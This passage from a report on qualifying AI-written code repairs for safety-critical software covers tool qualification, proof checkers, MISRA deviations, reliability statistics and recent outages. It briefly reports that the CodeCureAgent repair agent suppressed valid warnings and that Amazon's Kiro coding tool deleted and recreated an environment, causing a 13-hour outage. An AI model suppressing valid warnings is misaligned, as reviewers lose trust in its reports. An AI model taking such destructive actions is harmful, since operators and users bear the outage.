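KCG's developers could produce the evidence because the generator's job is precisely defined. The SCADE language has a mathematical definition, so each model has only one meaning, and anyone can check whether the C code preserves it. The developers wrote requirements for the generator, traced its source code to those requirements, and tested it about as strictly as Level A flight software is tested.

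The makers of a language model would struggle with each of these steps. A bug report in English may have several reasonable interpretations, so nobody can fully specify the right output in advance. Engineers cannot trace a model's billions of weights to requirements, and running every part of the network in a test would show little about how it handles the next bug. Settings that make the model give the same answer to the same prompt help with testing, but a small change in the prompt can still produce a different repair.

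Updates are another problem, because the FAA guidance calls for a new impact analysis when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, and ISO 26262 accepts evidence from past use only for the version that was used. A company could freeze a model that it runs itself, but it would then miss the improvements that make AI repair attractive.

The model can instead write a conventional repair script with a clear specification, like the one for U suffixes described earlier. Engineers can review the script, test it thoroughly and qualify it without trusting the model. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* notes that DO-330 is also meant to encourage use of its guidance outside aviation, so a carmaker could follow the same method.

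### Trusting a checker instead of the generator

A company can also use a generator it doesn't trust and have a reliable program check each result. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria, uses this approach for one of its hardest steps. A program that has not been proved correct decides which values the processor should keep in its fast internal memory. A much simpler checker examines each decision, and the developers have proved that it accepts only correct ones. A faulty decision can make compilation fail, but it cannot reach the finished program.

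The same arrangement could work for AI repairs. The model proposes a patch and a proof that the patch satisfies a stated property, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects them, regardless of how the model found the patch. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the aviation rules, lets proofs replace some tests and reviews. A company that relied on the checker's results would still have to qualify it, but a small program with an exact job is much easier to qualify than a language model.

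CompCert also shows the main weakness of this approach, which is that a valid proof can rest on a wrong description of the processor. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. In the proved parts of CompCert, they found none of the faults that made other compilers produce wrong code. But CompCert did generate some invalid instructions for PowerPC processors, because its formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught the error.

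Wei, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, apply the idea to AI-written Java. Their system converts the code into mathematical models, checks them with three verification tools, and sends each failure back to the language model as an instruction for the next attempt. They argue that AI-written code with minimal review has no path to certification under the safety standards, and that formal checks could provide one.

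The developer never has to read the formal models, which makes the method easier to use but could also hide a mistake in the property. For example, if the property is that a function never uses a null pointer, a null check that silently returns satisfies it, even if the check leaves a dangerous old result in place. Someone who understands the engine still has to confirm that the property covers what the function should do. Proof could save the most work when many repairs share one property, because a person can review the property once instead of reviewing every patch.

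### How engineers approve a MISRA deviation

When an analyser reports a real violation of a required MISRA guideline, a team can repair the code or apply for a deviation. A common reason to apply is that the program must access hardware in a way the guideline forbids. In the application, the team identifies the guideline and the code, explains why the code breaks the guideline, and assesses the risk and any precautions. The organisation's designated technical authority then approves or rejects the application.

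MISRA also provides for deviation permits, which describe in advance a kind of violation and the conditions under which it is acceptable. An engineer whose case fits a permit can cite it instead of writing a new justification. This resembles Meta's approval of whole classes of change, except that a permit allows code to stay as it is.

An AI tool can usefully find the relevant permit and draft the record. But CodeCureAgent suppressed valid warnings, which is a good reason to leave the decision with the technical authority.

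### The rules applied to the suffix and the null check

Adding a U suffix to 0x80000000 is the easier case. An authorised person could approve one change request for all such repairs, and each repair would then have to pass the compiler comparison and the static analyser. A carmaker could reasonably argue that these checks justify a TD1 rating, so the repair model would need no qualification even if nobody read the individual edits.

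The comparison program and the analyser need scrutiny because the company now relies on them. In aviation, the analyser would fall under criterion 3 if its report replaced a manual check of the coding rules. The comparison program might fall under criterion 2, because the company also uses the identical machine code to justify not repeating the tests. Both tools have narrow, testable jobs, so qualifying them is realistic.

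If adding a suffix to 0x7FFFFFFF reverses a comparison in the program, the machine code changes and the repair fails this check. An engineer should then review the repair and the affected comparison.

The null check creates work under every standard because it adds behaviour. In an abbreviated example from Zinovyeva and colleagues, the engine-speed check has a comment citing a requirement number, while the null check is only labelled a "null guard". An engineer has to find or write a requirement stating what should happen when the pointer is null. A new requirement of this kind does not come directly from a higher-level one, so DO-178C classes it as a derived requirement. Developers must pass it to the people responsible for the system's safety assessment, so a tool that inserted the check automatically would skip a safety decision as well as a code review.

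The new branch also needs tests. If every caller guarantees a valid pointer, tests of the whole program will never enter the branch, and engineers have to explain the missing coverage or test the function separately. Leaving the code alone and recording the guarantee may be better. Keeping a redundant check as an extra defence could require a deviation, because its condition would always give the same result.

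### What human-oversight law covers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, but it does require two people to confirm certain biometric identifications.

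A coding tool will usually fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy. A tool that repairs a brake controller's code at the factory is not a component of the car, and writing software is not on the list. A system that runs inside a medical device and repairs the device's code during use could be high-risk.

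Even AI inside a car or aircraft is not directly subject to Article 14. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for these products to each sector's laws, which must take its rules on high-risk systems into account. EASA proposed such requirements for aviation in November 2025. The Act's high-risk rules can, however, apply directly to medical devices. They would cover an AI system that helps diagnose patients, but would not automatically cover the tool that wrote its code.

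A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects in it. A manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that an AI tool wrote the faulty repair or that an engineer had approved it.

The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy raises a similar question of scope in finance. According to Kang, it requires human participation or oversight when a bank uses AI for strategic functions, along with controls on data quality, model evaluation, explainability and security. An AI system that decides who gets a loan clearly falls within the policy.

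It is less clear whether the policy applies when AI repairs the code of an ordinary program that approves loans, because no AI takes part in the decision. Kang extends the policy to such code because the bank is responsible for its software whoever or whatever wrote it. Even on that reading, the policy allows oversight instead of participation, so it does not clearly require a person to approve each repair.

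## Whether a good record on ordinary software carries over to rare, severe failures

A carmaker can offer past use as one kind of evidence when it qualifies a tool, but the largest records of automatic repair come from websites and business software. How much such a record helps depends on whether a bad repair to a vehicle would show up as quickly and do as little damage as one to a website. It also depends on how much can be inferred from a clean record about very rare failures.

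### Why deployment records persuade on the web

Meta's RADAR handles so many changes that even a fairly rare fault has many chances to appear. Because of the staged releases and fast rollback that Adams and colleagues describe, a mistaken decision to skip review tends to be noticed soon and do limited damage.

These conditions are weaker for a car, an implant such as a pacemaker, or the controller of a chemical plant.

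| Condition | Website | Car | Implant | Plant controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many changes | Thousands a day | Occasional releases | Few releases | Few releases |
| Failures show quickly | Often within hours | Some need a rare mix of speed, road and weather | Some look like the patient's illness | A shutdown function may wait years before it has to act |
| Rollback is cheap | Usually minutes | Every affected car needs an update | May need a clinic visit | May need a shutdown |

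Rolling back an edit also restores only the code. A shop can refund a customer it charged twice, but restoring the old braking software doesn't help someone who has already crashed. A carmaker should therefore judge reversibility by the harm a fault could do before anyone notices it, as well as by how easily engineers can undo the edit.

Faults can stay hidden in web software too. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) relays Microsoft's initial report on a November 2026 outage. A July fix contained a bug that could lock up servers under a certain type of load, and the bug went unnoticed for more than three months. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. But the fix would have counted as clean under a 60-day record like the one Meta uses for its AI repair recipes.

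Meta's record also leaves out the code most similar to a regulated company's, because RADAR excludes code under financial-reporting controls. A bank therefore could not use the record to justify repairing its accounting code automatically.

Even if Meta's error rate carried over to safety-critical code, the cost of an error would not. Suppose 999 in 1,000 wrong repairs cost $1,000 each and the other one costs $100 million. The average loss, L, is then about $101,000. After 500 wrong repairs, a team has a 61% chance of having seen none of the expensive ones. A team that hasn't seen one would estimate L at $1,000 and set its threshold for skipping review about 100 times too high.

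### The rule of three

If a tool gets a share e of its repairs wrong, and the repairs are independent, the chance that n repairs in a row are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on e is the error rate that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

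e ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean repairs in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Low enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 in 100 | Neither example |
| 150 | 2 in 100 | The reporting tool |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | The reporting tool |
| 150,000 | 2 in 100,000 | The braking function |

Kang would let a type of task move to a less strict tier after as few as 20 clean deployments. Twenty clean deployments rule out only error rates above about 14%, seven times the reporting tool's threshold.

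*Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers, which is about 1 per 100 million miles.

A good tool can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 2 in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of making 150,000 repairs without an error. For an 80% chance, its error rate would have to be at most about 1.5 in a million. One error raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 237,000 repairs in total.

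A repair counts as clean here if somebody has checked it and found it correct. A deployment without an incident is weaker evidence, because a fault may not have shown up yet. If monitoring reveals only 1 in 10 wrong repairs, 150 deployments without an incident rule out only error rates above about 20%. Checking 150,000 repairs at ten minutes each would take one engineer about 15 years.

### What a model update does to the record

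The rule of three assumes that repairs are independent of each other and that future repairs resemble past ones. Repairs that share a cause provide less evidence, so 150 identical edits from one script are closer to one piece of evidence than to 150.

A model update breaks the assumption that the past record still applies, even if the code and the prompts stay the same. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but more on null checks, and the old model's record cannot show this.

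Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for the chance that a method succeeds next time. If it has succeeded all n times so far, and nothing else is known about it, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose a supplier has released ten versions of a repair model, and each has met the braking function's threshold. The chance that the eleventh also meets it is 11/12, or about 92%. If a bad version gets one repair in 100 wrong, the 8% chance of a bad version alone adds about 83 errors per 100,000 repairs to the expected error rate, some 40 times the threshold.

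Discarding the old record may also be too strict. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer in the same city. Summer has fewer hazardous conditions, and an assessor is 90% confident that it is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car's software stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. Nobody has established how much an earlier repair model's record should count towards a new model's.

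### The limits of reliability testing

Aviation targets, which apply to running software rather than to edits, are even harder to test than a repair tool's error rate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system that is allowed at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

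Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the improvement in a program as its bugs were fixed, using data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a program has run for some time without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only 50%. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testing would be unlikely to find such a fault, but a million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate 5,000 years of running in about six weeks.

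The same data show that in some large systems, after a long history of fixes, another fix was as likely to make the software less reliable as more reliable. This supports MISRA's advice to consider leaving proven code alone.

Safety standards reflect the limits of statistical evidence for software reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the aviation standard gives no guidance on methods that predict software reliability from development data, because its writers did not trust the results. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

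### Adding prior evidence

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that their earlier argument set one numerical limit for all software. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, although engineers then had to worry more about whether the test equipment could recognise a wrong result. The limit for a given system also depends on the other evidence available.

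Conservative Bayesian inference combines a record of operation with other evidence. Engineers state only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to road tests of self-driving cars.

Suppose a proof and a careful review make engineers 90% sure that a repair script never makes a wrong edit, but they have no idea how often it errs if it is flawed. Even in the worst case, where a flaw is rare enough to escape the test but common enough to matter, about 2,000 clean repairs would bring the expected error rate down to 2 in 100,000. Engineers who were only 50% sure would need about 14,000 clean repairs, and those with no prior evidence would need about 50,000 by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. These figures are all below 150,000 because they are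 for the expected error rate, which the escalation rule uses, rather than a 95% upper bound.

The saving depends on whether the engineers' 90% confidence is justified. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where the pre-operation assessment was badly wrong. Strigini (2025) illustrates how such doubt affects a safety claim. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but 10% have a risk of 1 in 100, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Safe operation under strict monitoring then gradually lowers that figure.

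Another solution is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separate, simple safety mechanisms, and note that British nuclear guidelines never assumed safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose an independent limiter prevents the harm from 99 in 100 wrong repairs to the braking function. The average loss from a wrong repair then falls from $6 million to $60,000, and the threshold rises to 2 in 1,000, which 1,500 clean repairs could support. The repair tool must not be able to edit the limiter's code, and the carmaker would need good evidence that the limiter works.

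### Incidents linked to AI-assisted changes

Every outage that follows a change involves both the change and the safeguards that should have stopped it or limited its effects. Public accounts often blame AI for the change without examining the safeguards.

Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. One blocked checkout and account access for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal note listed new uses of generative AI, whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", among the contributing factors.

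Amazon's public account is narrower, saying that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool, The Safety Mag reports. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to its own systems, which let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

Requiring a senior engineer's approval might have caught the bad advice, though Amazon denies adopting that rule afterwards. But by Amazon's account, the missing safeguard was a limit on how far one error could spread, which would help whether a person or an AI tool made the error. Amazon's temporary restrictions on changing its most important systems are closer to such a limit.

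eWeek's *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports an earlier case at Amazon's cloud business, a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, deleted and recreated an environment. According to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*, Amazon called its December outages "extremely limited" and has tended to describe such incidents as access problems. If this outage was an access problem, the missing safeguard was a restriction on what the tool could do. Reviewing every patch might not have helped, because deleting an environment is not a patch.

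In November 2026, AI contributed to outages in a different way. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the US National Security Agency linked failures to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) likewise describes IT teams rushing to fix such flaws with patches that sometimes caused system failures. Attackers can use a security flaw while its fix waits for review, a risk that web companies rarely face with routine changes. But a patch released without checks can cause an outage, when the attack it was meant to prevent might never have happened.

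Other outages that month had no known link to AI. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes Microsoft's failure and one at the FAA the next day that stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. In both cases, a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards did not detect or contain.

These incidents don't show whether AI-made changes fail more often than human ones, because nobody has published the number of changes of each kind. Surveys have the same weakness. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations had had outages caused by AI code. An organisation that merges 10,000 AI-written changes has an 80% chance of at least one outage even if only 1 change in 6,200 causes one.

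### Collecting evidence that applies

A carmaker can gather more relevant evidence by running the tool in shadow operation, where it writes repairs that nobody applies and engineers compare them with their own. This measures the tool's error rate on safety-critical code without putting drivers at risk.

The carmaker can also run the repaired code in vehicles alongside the existing code, while only the existing code controls the car. For the missing null check, the repaired code could record whether the pointer is ever null on the road. This works less well for code whose actions affect what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car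 had not braked.

Once automatic repair begins, random audits can check whether the error rate stays low. Suppose the reporting tool receives 1,000 automatic repairs a month and engineers thoroughly check 50 of them. Three months with no wrong repairs found supply the 150 repairs that the tool's threshold requires. The audits also give some warning of a bad model update. If the team investigates whenever a month's sample contains at least two wrong repairs, it has a 72% chance of investigating in the first month after the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. If the rate stays at 1%, the chance of a false alarm is 9% each month.

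The sample has to be random, because repairs that engineers pick because they look suspicious don't represent the rest. For a car, engineers can audit repairs after the tool merges them but before release, while they are still easy to undo. But at 50 audits a month, collecting 150,000 clean repairs for the braking function would take 250 years.

Staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can reach. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose expanding a new system's use only as fast as its safe operation justifies. Littlewood and Strigini's 50% result shows why the first stages also need other evidence. With no prior evidence, a stage that adds as many driving hours as all the earlier stages combined has a 50% chance of producing the first failure. To keep that chance to 1%, each stage could add only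 about 1% to the total hours so far.

Companies can also pool their data. A carmaker that makes 500 repairs a year to braking code would need 300 years to reach 150,000, while 30 such companies together would need 10. A language model used for repairs would change many times in those 10 years, so pooling is more promising for fixed scripts. Pooling could also expose severe failures that no single company sees often enough to recognise. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called the lack of such records a missed opportunity and wanted ways to counter the commercial incentives for secrecy.

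Shared records would need to describe each failure in detail. Salako and Muhammad show that logs that record only that a system failed, not how, can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A count of reverted repairs has this problem because a reverted spelling correction adds as much to it as a reverted repair that disabled a brake warning.
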